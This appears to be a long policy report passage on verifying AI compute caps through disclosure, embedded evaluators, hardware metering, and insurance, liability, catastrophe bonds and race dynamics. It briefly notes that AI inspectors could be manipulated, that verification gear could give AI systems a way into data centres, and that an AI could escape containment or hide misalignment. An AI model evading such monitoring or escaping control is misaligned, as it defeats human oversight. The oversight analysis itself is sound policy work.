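Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry legal penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial filings or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. With legal liability, a chief executive and board would want to be sure the numbers were right, and might investigate their own staff more thoroughly than an outsider could.

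Financial filings do not yet serve this purpose. Anthropic filed documents for its share offering on 26 October. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, found that the company had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or disclosed how much it pays each of them. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more disclosure, partly because the filing will set a precedent for other AI companies. The regulator could also ask how the company divides its compute, though a report for investors would probably come out much less often than every two weeks.

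Even two weeks could be too long to detect a violation. At ten times today's pace, two weeks would bring as much progress as 20 weeks do now. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that an intelligence explosion might already be over if detecting it took several days. Disclosure can therefore show whether a company generally keeps to a cap, but catching a fast-moving violation requires continuous monitoring.

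### What a 6% error does to a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company can evade it by using unlogged computing or by labeling capability work as something else. A team under pressure may also do either without meaning to lie, by renting outside computing that nobody thinks to report or by sincerely describing its project in whichever way keeps it funded. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around it. Nobody has tested that figure at an AI company.

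The effect of the 6% depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the company's reported capability compute, a reported 15% could really be 15.9%. In the earlier example, where a 15% cap delays 18 months of progress by nine months, an error that small would shorten the delay by less than two weeks.

If it means six percentage points of total compute, a reported 15% could be 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows. The delay would fall from nine months to just under seven. Most of the delay would remain, which is a good argument for not waiting until auditing is perfect.

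A regulator could allow for the larger error by capping reported capability work at 9%, which would keep the true figure below 15% in the worst case. But a company that reported accurately would then be limited to 9%, and its delay would grow from nine months to nearly 13. Poor auditing therefore penalises honest companies, which would gain considerably from better auditing.

The same error is much more serious under a waiting period. A cap fails gradually as unseen computing grows, but a waiting period can fail if the newest model does research on even a small part of the company's chips. Chan and colleagues estimated that all of OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. On that estimate, 6% of the compute could run the equivalent of 1.2 million, or 120,000 if the estimate is ten times too high. These AI researchers would still need compute for experiments, but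 their ideas could spread to the rest of the company. A waiting period is easier to write into law than a cap, but probably harder to check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors can also work inside the company. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both now let in some embedded evaluators. The OpenAI terms below come from its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

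| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Much like an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

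Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, though METR has wider access and more freedom to publish than the others. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic can still remove sensitive findings. Anthropic's arrangement gives one team a wide view, while OpenAI's brings in more kinds of expertise but could miss a violation that falls outside every agreed scope.

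The right to publish is a real improvement: in June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Redaction is now the bigger obstacle. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of misalignment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The redactions were much heavier in the autumn study of Anthropic's research speed. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Companies seem to be most secretive about the information an auditor needs to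 check a speed limit.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if held to the legal standard of independence for accountants.

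Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. METR takes no payment, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic among the companies that have supplied access and tokens. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in ran on credits that OpenAI paid for, and puts the cost of one investigation at $400,000 in tokens. An evaluator that needs a company's free tokens to do its job hardly meets Anthropic's own criteria, which say that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

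So far this dependence has not kept METR from criticising Anthropic's risk reports. But Gyges is right about authority, because six guests can report that a company is breaking its promises but can't make it stop. They also can't trace every job on hundreds of thousands of chips. They would be most useful alongside a disclosure scheme, checking whether the log matches what people in the office are working on.

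Public institutions could make evaluators less dependent on AI companies. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to place its own staff in those companies and to organise a group of outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for credible oversight of auditors, clear liability rules and many more auditors. It also proposes standard "assurance levels", so that readers can tell what an audit can establish. Such institutions take time to build. According to Stan, California passed SB 813 to certify independent verifiers by 2028. The limits in SB 27 would begin in April 2027, so companies could be under a cap for months before any certified auditor existed.

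### Checking the hardware

Logs and interviews depend on what a company chooses to record and show. Hardware checks depend on it less. IFP describes four kinds:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices in the data centre record signals such as power draw, which differ between training and inference | A company might disguise the signals or tamper with the meter |
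| Chip mechanisms | Secure parts of the chip report what code it is running | Today's versions are limited |
| Spot checks | A trusted system re-runs a small sample of jobs and compares the results | It misses jobs that nobody declared |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI examines confidential records, gives a minimal answer and wipes its memory | The company might manipulate the inspector |

Metering has advanced quickly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor coil to record 23.4 hours of the electric current going into an AI chip. Kimpson then trained a detector only on permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among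 inference, typically within three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is impressive for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large data centre would need to combine the readings or require several alarms in a row. The recording of permitted work must also be accurate. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor sounded almost constantly during idle periods, so the mistake was obvious. When the recording secretly included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any warning sign. Somebody trustworthy therefore has to watch the company make the recording.

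Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some of this physical checking. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a particular answer came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for producing such proofs, as a possible part of a toolkit for checking pacing rules. IFP considered the overhead of such proofs unacceptably high for frontier work, but noted that earlier prize competitions made this kind of cryptography 2.3 to 11.3 times as fast on average. Even with no overhead, proofs would cover only the answers that a company chose to prove, so they couldn't rule out other work on other chips.

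Any one of these methods could fail, so a serious system would combine several. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network connections between servers, re-running work to check it, and monitoring the equipment physically. The system would then issue a report in a format both sides had agreed on, with no other information. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment.

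IFP counts barely 50 people working on the technical problem worldwide, and calls even that count optimistic. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a conference on the subject in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), though they may not all work on it full time. The tools are not ready to deploy. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that an international pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen.

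To speed this up, IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. It would set goals and deadlines, give grants, lend hardware for experiments and coordinate construction of a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Hardware is a large part of the cost. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend on chips. The tools could also have other uses, such as proving that a model was not trained on dangerous virology data.

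The consortium would also run a contest in which teams each get a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking their agreements undetected or for proving that another team had broken theirs. IFP admits that no contest could match the skill of a hostile intelligence service, but the contest would be a much harder test than developers set for their own designs.

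IFP thinks a country may be able to enforce domestic limits today through the threat of legal action alone. A company that lies to its own government risks being exposed by whistleblowers, fined and prosecuted. This kind of enforcement doesn't require new sensors, so hardware checks matter most between parties that cannot take each other to court.

### Trade secrets and lasting surveillance

Anthropic says it cannot publish some information about compute and training because it is commercially sensitive. But the public part of a compute disclosure would reveal fairly little. A rival would learn that a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, but not how many chips it has or what the research found, and the sample of projects would exclude capability research. The auditor would see far more, including code and datasets, so companies would need strict confidentiality rules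 for auditors and perhaps a ban on their joining a competitor soon after an audit.

IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, and considers the commercial concerns manageable. But it opposes requiring this by law, and would limit legal mandates to information about managing risks. Voluntary figures would help researchers estimate how fast AI is progressing. They could not be used to enforce a cap, because a company close to its limit could stop publishing them.

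Surveillance is a more serious objection, because the people being watched would include customers. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, the log ties each outside request to an account and keeps the conversation, unless the customer has a contract that forbids retention. AI companies already hold much of this material, but regular access would give an auditor or a government agency a record of what a great many people had asked, which officials could later use for other purposes. A permanent central copy of these logs would fail one of IFP's tests for any policy, that it should not create an apparatus someone is likely to misuse.

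The design of the checks can reduce this danger. Auditors could inspect the logs on the company's premises and take away only totals. A power meter can show that a chip is training a model without recording anybody's words, and a government can remove it when the law expires. A mechanism built into a chip lasts as long as the chip does, even if the law expires first. Governments should therefore prefer external meters wherever they are accurate enough. IFP adds that some verification equipment could give spies, or the AI systems themselves, a new way into a data centre, which is another reason to install no more of it than checking the limit requires.

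## Insurance, liability and reserves for the losses that remain

Even a developer that keeps to every limit can cause harm, and somebody has to bear the cost. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Market insurance moves the loss to someone else, self-insurance makes it smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. (Insurers often use "self-insurance" in another sense, for a company that pays its losses out of its own savings.)

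| Approach | Effect on the loss | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market insurance | Someone else pays | Liability policies, industry pools, catastrophe bonds, state backstops |
| Self-insurance | It is smaller | Vaccine stockpiles, backup systems, help for people who lose their jobs |
| Self-protection | It is less likely | Compute caps, waiting periods, tests before internal deployment |

A developer with insurance has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the 1972 paper, customers still have a reason to be careful if doing so lowers their premiums. But if the insurer can't observe how careful they are, insurance will usually discourage precautions. Whether insurance makes AI development safer therefore depends largely on whether insurers can tell a careful developer from a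 careless one.

### Why a company can ignore most of a catastrophe

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year, a tenth of the total. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

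Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it saves the company's owners only $50 million, so a company that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

Ordinary insurance does little to cover harm too large for any company to pay for, because such harm begins well above the limit of private cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) puts the most cover that any company can buy commercially at about $20 billion. The company in the example already has $100 billion to lose, so a $20 billion policy would mostly replace money that victims could have collected anyway. Trout likewise expects insurance to make little difference to whether the largest developers can pay. It would help more with smaller developers, which a $20 billion claim could bankrupt.

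### Making companies face the full cost

One remedy is for the government to insure the losses that the company can't pay and charge the company a fee. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory scheme of this kind with fees based on risk. In the example, the fee would be 0.1% of $900 billion, or $900 million a year. The safety measure would lower the fee by $450 million and the company's own expected loss by $50 million, so the company would save $500 million by spending $300 million.

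The fee works like a tax on risk, so it could give developers a reason to avoid even a disaster that would leave nobody to compensate. But someone has to know that the chance of disaster is 0.1% and notice when it halves. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a method designed to reward honest answers. Honest experts can still be wrong, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that even well-informed outsiders can't yet measure such risks precisely. If adopting the safety measure didn't lower a company's fee, the company would again have little reason to adopt it.

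A second remedy copies American law on nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers liable for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The liability would be:

- **strict**, so that victims need not prove that the developer was careless;
- **exclusive**, so that only the developer is liable, and insurers know whose risk they are covering;
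- **limited**, so that insurers know the most they could have to pay.

Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium replaces a distant, uncertain cost with an immediate, certain one.

The limit on liability is harder to defend. Trout thinks raising it much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But in the example, with a $200 billion limit and full insurance, the company would pay for only $200 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. The safety measure would cost $300 million and reduce the company's expected payments by $100 million, so the company would still refuse to adopt it.

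Nuclear power offers good evidence that insurers can improve safety. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and bases premiums partly on what they find. Plant owners also have their own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which requires its members to join an industry safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. However, nuclear power also has a public regulator that can intervene if the industry fails, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

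*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal to punish near misses. A company can usually pay for a near miss, so courts could add punitive damages to cover the catastrophe that might have happened. If there were 20 near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss would be 2% a year. Courts would then need to charge $45 billion for each near miss, a twentieth of the $900 billion that the company could never pay. The company's expected cost would be $900 million a year, the same as the government's fee.

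Unlike the fee, this charge doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk in advance. But a court would have to decide how close an event like the Hugging Face break-in came to something much worse, and a company facing a $45 billion penalty would have a strong reason to hide its near misses. A measure that made catastrophes rarer without reducing near misses would also save the company very little.

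The rest of the industry could pay the damages that a bankrupt developer can't. In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman calls this "shared residual liability". Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Companies would have a reason to watch each other's safety. But the formula would reward a company for doing less, not for doing the same work more carefully.

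There might also not be enough money to pay for the losses. If the industry consisted of five companies worth $100 billion each, they could pay at most half of a $1 trillion loss, and their value would probably collapse just when they had to pay.

All these remedies can operate alongside direct regulation, and Amodei has said that regulation should not weaken companies' liability.

### The layers of cover

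No single source of money is large enough, so Trout, Koyejo and colleagues sketch a preliminary "coverage tower" in which each layer pays for losses too large for the layers below. They don't specify the size of each layer.

| Layer | Who pays | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurance companies | The first layer of nuclear cover, about $500 million | Insurers avoid very large or unfamiliar risks |
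| Industry mutual | Developers, through an insurer they own together | NEIL | One event could hurt all the members |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | About 0.5% of cyber insurance | High cost |
| Special liability rules | The rest of the industry, if one company can't pay | The second layer of nuclear cover, about $13 billion | Companies may not have enough |
| State backstop | Taxpayers | The third layer of nuclear cover | Carelessness, if the cover is free |

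Trout and colleagues expect private markets to cope with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. As a rule of thumb, they treat any loss above $50 billion as a risk to society as a whole, which private insurers mostly can't cover. In a $1 trillion disaster, $20 billion of private insurance would pay 2% of the cost. If all five companies in the example also gave up everything they owned, the government would still have to pay nearly half.

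Governments tend to pay for disasters whether or not they have promised to. If they promise in advance, they can ask for something in return, such as better security, more openness or a premium. The nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest net income, but its terrorism scheme is purely a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 also show why governments should arrange a backstop early. Insurers had not expected losses on that scale and quickly stopped covering terrorism. Banks and aircraft owners required that cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines grounded planes until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers, investors and customers all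 withdrew at once.

### What insurers cover today

Most existing cover for AI is accidental. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Silent cover can help a business whose chatbot gives a customer false information, but the insurer has not charged for the risk and may dispute the claim.

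Insurers are now closing this gap by excluding AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. A few specialists sell policies that cover AI risks, including false outputs, data leaks and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million.

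Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before the new exclusions. According to Trout's 2025 article, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model shut down a power grid might therefore have no coverage for the losses.

Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI insurance by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. Their group includes staff from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes one of those standards and would gain from a larger market. The forecast is about everyday business risks much more than runaway AI research.

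### When insurance makes developers safer

Trout (2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that mainly harm people other than the company's customers. Those people can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can. Insurance can also counter overconfidence, and an insurer that covers a whole industry has a reason to pay for safety research that no single company would fund.

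Insurers do this best when they specialise, face little competition and are owned by their policyholders, and worst when many general insurers compete for a new market. Competing insurers may set low prices to attract customers and then learn from the claims, and their rivals may benefit from any safety advice they pay for. Trout compares two laws that would produce these different results.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
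|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many harms, mostly small | Named catastrophes that insurers may not exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that doesn't belong to one developer alone |
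| Likely result | Price competition and little research into catastrophes | One specialist insurer that studies them closely |

The broad law would be easier to satisfy but would achieve little. A large developer would insure itself through a subsidiary, which would have no more reason than its owner to care about harm to third parties.

Under the narrow law, insurers would probably refuse at first. Trout's conversations with them suggest they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but little above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers did not. Trout prefers the mutual because it could borrow engineers from the developers, would return any surplus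 to them and would probably invest more in preventing losses.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, raise the strongest objection. Cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure individual companies are, and AI is newer and changes faster. Trout agrees that this is a serious problem but replies that an insurer can still require basic precautions, just as cyber insurers require a second login step. It can also charge companies more for operating on a larger scale, which discourages risky activity even if it doesn't reward care.

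That reply is fairly convincing when the risk is carelessness. An insurer could check that test networks have no route to the internet, and would have reason to raise premiums after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The reply is much less convincing for hidden misalignment, which an insurer has no better way to detect than METR does. Premiums based on how many customers use a model would also fail to reflect the risk from the feedback loop, which can run without any customers.

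Rapid AI progress makes pricing even harder. Insurers usually learn from past claims, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes the lack of historical data as the core challenge in insuring AI. Trout and colleagues add that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so the insurer could end the year covering a very different risk from the one it priced.

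### How a catastrophe bond would work

A catastrophe bond raises the money before the disaster, so nobody has to depend on an insurer's solvency afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes one for AI. With its most favourable assumptions, the arrangement looks like this:

- **Collateral:** investors put $500 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets.
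- **Expected loss:** AI Frontiers guesses that investors will lose 2% of this money a year on average, or $10 million.
- **Spread:** investors want extra pay for taking an unfamiliar risk. At four times the expected loss, this is another 8%, or $40 million.
- **Annual payment:** the developers pay 10% in total, or $50 million a year. Five developers would pay $10 million each.
- **Trigger:** the contract defines the event that releases the money.
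- **Payout:** if the event happens, some or all of the $500 million goes towards the losses. If it doesn't, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

If the bond lasted three years and the trigger released all the collateral, investors would collect $150 million and face about a 6% chance of losing the $500 million. If the spread were six times the expected loss, the developers' $50 million a year would support only about $350 million of collateral.

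Choosing a trigger for payouts means balancing speed against accuracy. A court's award of damages is accurate but can take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, allows a quick payout but may not match the actual harm. A trigger based on total losses across the industry avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but makes each company less responsible for its own mistakes. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court has confirmed liability.

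To reward safety, each developer's payment would also rise or fall with an independent rating of its precautions, which again requires someone who can rate them. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors could also refuse because they didn't understand the risk. In the example, four fifths of the price is compensation for taking the risk at all, so the price is a poor measure of the odds. Trout and colleagues also doubt that a bond could replace expert assessment, because developers know so much more than investors.

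Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually cause stock markets to fall. An AI disaster probably would, so investors would lose on both the bond and their technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests they could also bet against those shares, though this would add to the cost.

The sums are also small. Artemis's *Catastrophe Bond ILS Market Report Q2 2026* (2026) valued the entire catastrophe bond market at $65.6 billion in June, and Artemis's figure had risen to $67.6 billion by late November. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) estimates that natural disasters cause $171 billion of insured property losses in an average year. If a $1 trillion AI disaster harmed 100 million people, a $500 million bond would pay them $5 each.

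### A bond that pays when progress speeds up

A trigger could instead depend on the pace of AI progress. Suppose a government sponsors a $500 million bond that pays out if an independent auditor finds AI advancing at three times its earlier pace for two quarters in a row. The money would arrive before any disaster, while banks and courts still worked. It could pay for safety testing, urgent software repairs or help for workers. The $500 million would also cover about six years of the $84 million in annual funding that IFP wants for CAISI.

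The World Bank tried something similar for pandemics after the Ebola crisis of 2014. It set up a fund for the world's poorest countries, financed partly by bonds that would pay out in a large outbreak. One condition for payment was that cases were growing fast enough in eligible countries. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* recorded more than 292,000 cases of Covid-19 in 187 countries and territories by 22 March 2020. The growth condition was still unmet on 14 April.

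Investors in the World Bank's pandemic bond had received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February, but countries had to wait until mid-May for payouts, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020). The World Bank finished transferring the $195.84 million by the end of September (World Bank, 2020) and dropped its plans for a second bond.

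The fund did have one feature worth copying. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) describes a separate pot of donations that a committee could spend on outbreaks that didn't meet the bonds' strict conditions. Such conditions protect investors from arbitrary decisions, but somebody also needs money to spend on emergencies that the conditions wrongly exclude.

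A bond tied to AI progress would have further problems:

- **Disputed measurements.** Reasonable estimates of Anthropic's acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9. With $500 million at stake, investors would have a strong reason to challenge whichever method the auditor used.
- **Manipulation.** Developers control most of the data. If they received the payout, they would profit from speeding up, and if the government received it, their staff could still bet on figures that nobody else had seen.
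- **Payments that don't match losses.** Fast progress might do no harm, while a serious accident could happen when progress was slow.
- **Delay.** At ten times today's pace, the two quarters needed to confirm the trigger would bring five years of progress.

This trigger is better than a disaster trigger in one respect. Rapid progress might raise the value of AI companies, so investors who own their shares could gain on the shares while losing on the bond.

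Even so, a rich country has little need for such a bond. The United States can borrow $500 million at short notice for much less than $50 million a year, and could spend the difference on preparing now. The bond makes more sense for poorer countries that can't borrow easily in a crisis and have no AI companies to tax. They would need a simple trigger and a reserve they could use whether or not the trigger was met.

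### Losses that no insurer can pay

No payout can compensate for human extinction, and money would help little after a permanent loss of control over AI. Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against extinction, but argue that insuring related, smaller disasters could make it less likely. For example, better containment might prevent both a costly break-in and a much worse escape by an AI.

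This is plausible where both have the same cause, but the insurer is judgment-proof too. If its policy has a limit of $20 billion, it loses no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $20 billion one. It therefore has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one, and might prefer precautions against many moderate accidents to precautions against a single enormous one.

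Insurers can also fail in disasters that people survive. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that pay $10 million each, with a 1% chance of a claim on each policy in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will almost never need more than $300 million. But if every customer relies on the same AI model, there might be a 1% chance that they all claim in the same year. The insurer would still pay an average of $100 million a year, but it would owe $10 billion in a year when they all claimed.

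A single fault in an AI model could affect thousands of policyholders, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A market crash would also shrink the investments that insurers use to pay claims, including those of insurers that had never covered AI. An industry mutual is even more vulnerable, because the disaster that produced the claim could ruin the companies that have to pay it.

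### Spending to make the losses smaller

Governments can reduce these losses directly, without deciding who was to blame. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction between self-insurance (reducing the size of a loss) and self-protection (reducing its probability) to whole countries. When private insurers can't cover a disaster, a country has few options besides these two.

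IFP argues that this kind of resilience would also raise the level of danger at which a government needed to slow AI research. It estimates that Chinese and openly available models lag the frontier by about eight months, so holding back an American model protects the public only for a while. Defenders have to use that time. For cybersecurity, IFP's proposals include:

- "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort to give defenders AI tools and free computing power, so that they can repair flaws in widely used open-source software before attackers exploit them;
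- "The Great Refactor", which would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents some common security flaws;
- a system that lets internet, cloud and financial companies share data and track attacks across thousands of targets.

IFP proposes that the United States spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for biological threats, in which laboratories would sequence genetic material from travellers, wastewater and patients to find new diseases before they spread widely. It also wants larger stockpiles of respirators and medicines, and factories that can start making new treatments quickly. These measures are self-insurance because they limit an outbreak. IFP would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, which is self-protection because it makes an attack less likely.

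The early-warning system looks like very good value. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from Covid-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. If early warning reduced such a loss by 1%, it would save $100 billion, so a system that costs $80 million a year would pay for itself if a pandemic of that size came more than once every 1,250 years. This calculation doesn't depend on AI. By comparison, five developers would pay $50 million a year for a bond that could never pay out more than $500 million.

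IFP acknowledges that experts disagree about how much AI would help a novice make a biological weapon, and that tests up to mid-2025 found no significant effect. But stockpiles and factories take years to build, so waiting for clear evidence could leave too little time to build them. Cyber defence also needs continuing investment. IFP estimates that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks doubles about every five months, so this year's repairs may not be enough next year.

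Sudden job losses need a different response because usually nobody has done anything wrong. A company that lawfully sells a cheaper substitute for accountants is not liable to the accountants, so liability insurance would pay them nothing. Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums for a state backstop could help fund programmes for people whose lives AI disrupts.

Premiums alone would cover little of the cost of mass job losses. Suppose five million people lost their jobs within a year and each needed $30,000 of support, for a total of $150 billion. If five developers each paid the $900 million annual fee from the earlier example, the fund would take more than 33 years to collect that much. A government would have to pay for most of the support through taxes or borrowing.

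A smaller reserve could still be useful. The first month of support would cost $12.5 billion, which the same fees would cover in less than three years. With that money available, and rules already in place for who qualifies and how payments are made, a government could send the first payments while its legislature decided how to fund the rest.

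## Holding back when rival companies and countries may not

Caps, waiting periods and staged deployment slow down whoever adopts them. If a rival doesn't slow down too, a careful developer may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic warned in June that slowing down unilaterally could reduce overall safety for this reason, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The warning is right about only some races, and a simple game helps to show which.

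### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, a leader and a rival, each choose between slowing down and racing. Each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 25% if both race. If only one races, it gains 20 units from getting ahead and the other loses 20. The table shows the leader's average result, then the rival's.

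| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader slows down | −5, −5 | −40, 0 |
| Leader races | 0, −40 | −25, −25 |

If the rival slows down, the leader does better by racing (0 instead of −5). If the rival races, the leader still does better by racing (−25 instead of −40). The rival faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get −25, although each would get −5 if both slowed down.

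The dilemma arises only because getting ahead is worth so much. With other values, the same game comes out differently.

| Value of getting ahead | Best choice if the rival slows down | Best choice if the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Slow down | Slow down | Slowing down alone helps |
| 5 to 15 | Slow down | Race | Each will slow down if it expects the other to |
| Above 15 | Race | Race | Nobody slows down without an enforceable deal |

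The value of getting ahead would be low if rivals could copy each advance within weeks, or if the leader were so far in front that a short pause changed nothing. It would be far above 15 if an intelligence explosion made a lead of a few months decisive. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That is true in the middle row, provided each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, a condition Wagman (2026) makes explicit in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, neither of which requires trust.

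Verification can make a deal hold even in the bottom row. Suppose the results in the game build up evenly over a year, and a developer that discovers cheating starts racing at once. If getting ahead is worth $A$, a cheat who stays hidden for a fraction $u$ of the year gets

$$u(A-20) - 25(1-u),$$

while keeping to the deal gets −5. Cheating therefore pays only if

$$u > \frac{20}{A+5}.$$

The cheat has to stay hidden for nearly ten months when $A$ is 20, just over four months when $A$ is 50, and about five weeks when $A$ is 200. So the more decisive a lead would be, the faster inspectors have to work. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that auditors can independently check limits on frontier development. But even good auditing might be too slow if progress became explosive, because a cheat's gains would no longer build up evenly and a few hidden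 weeks could decide the race.

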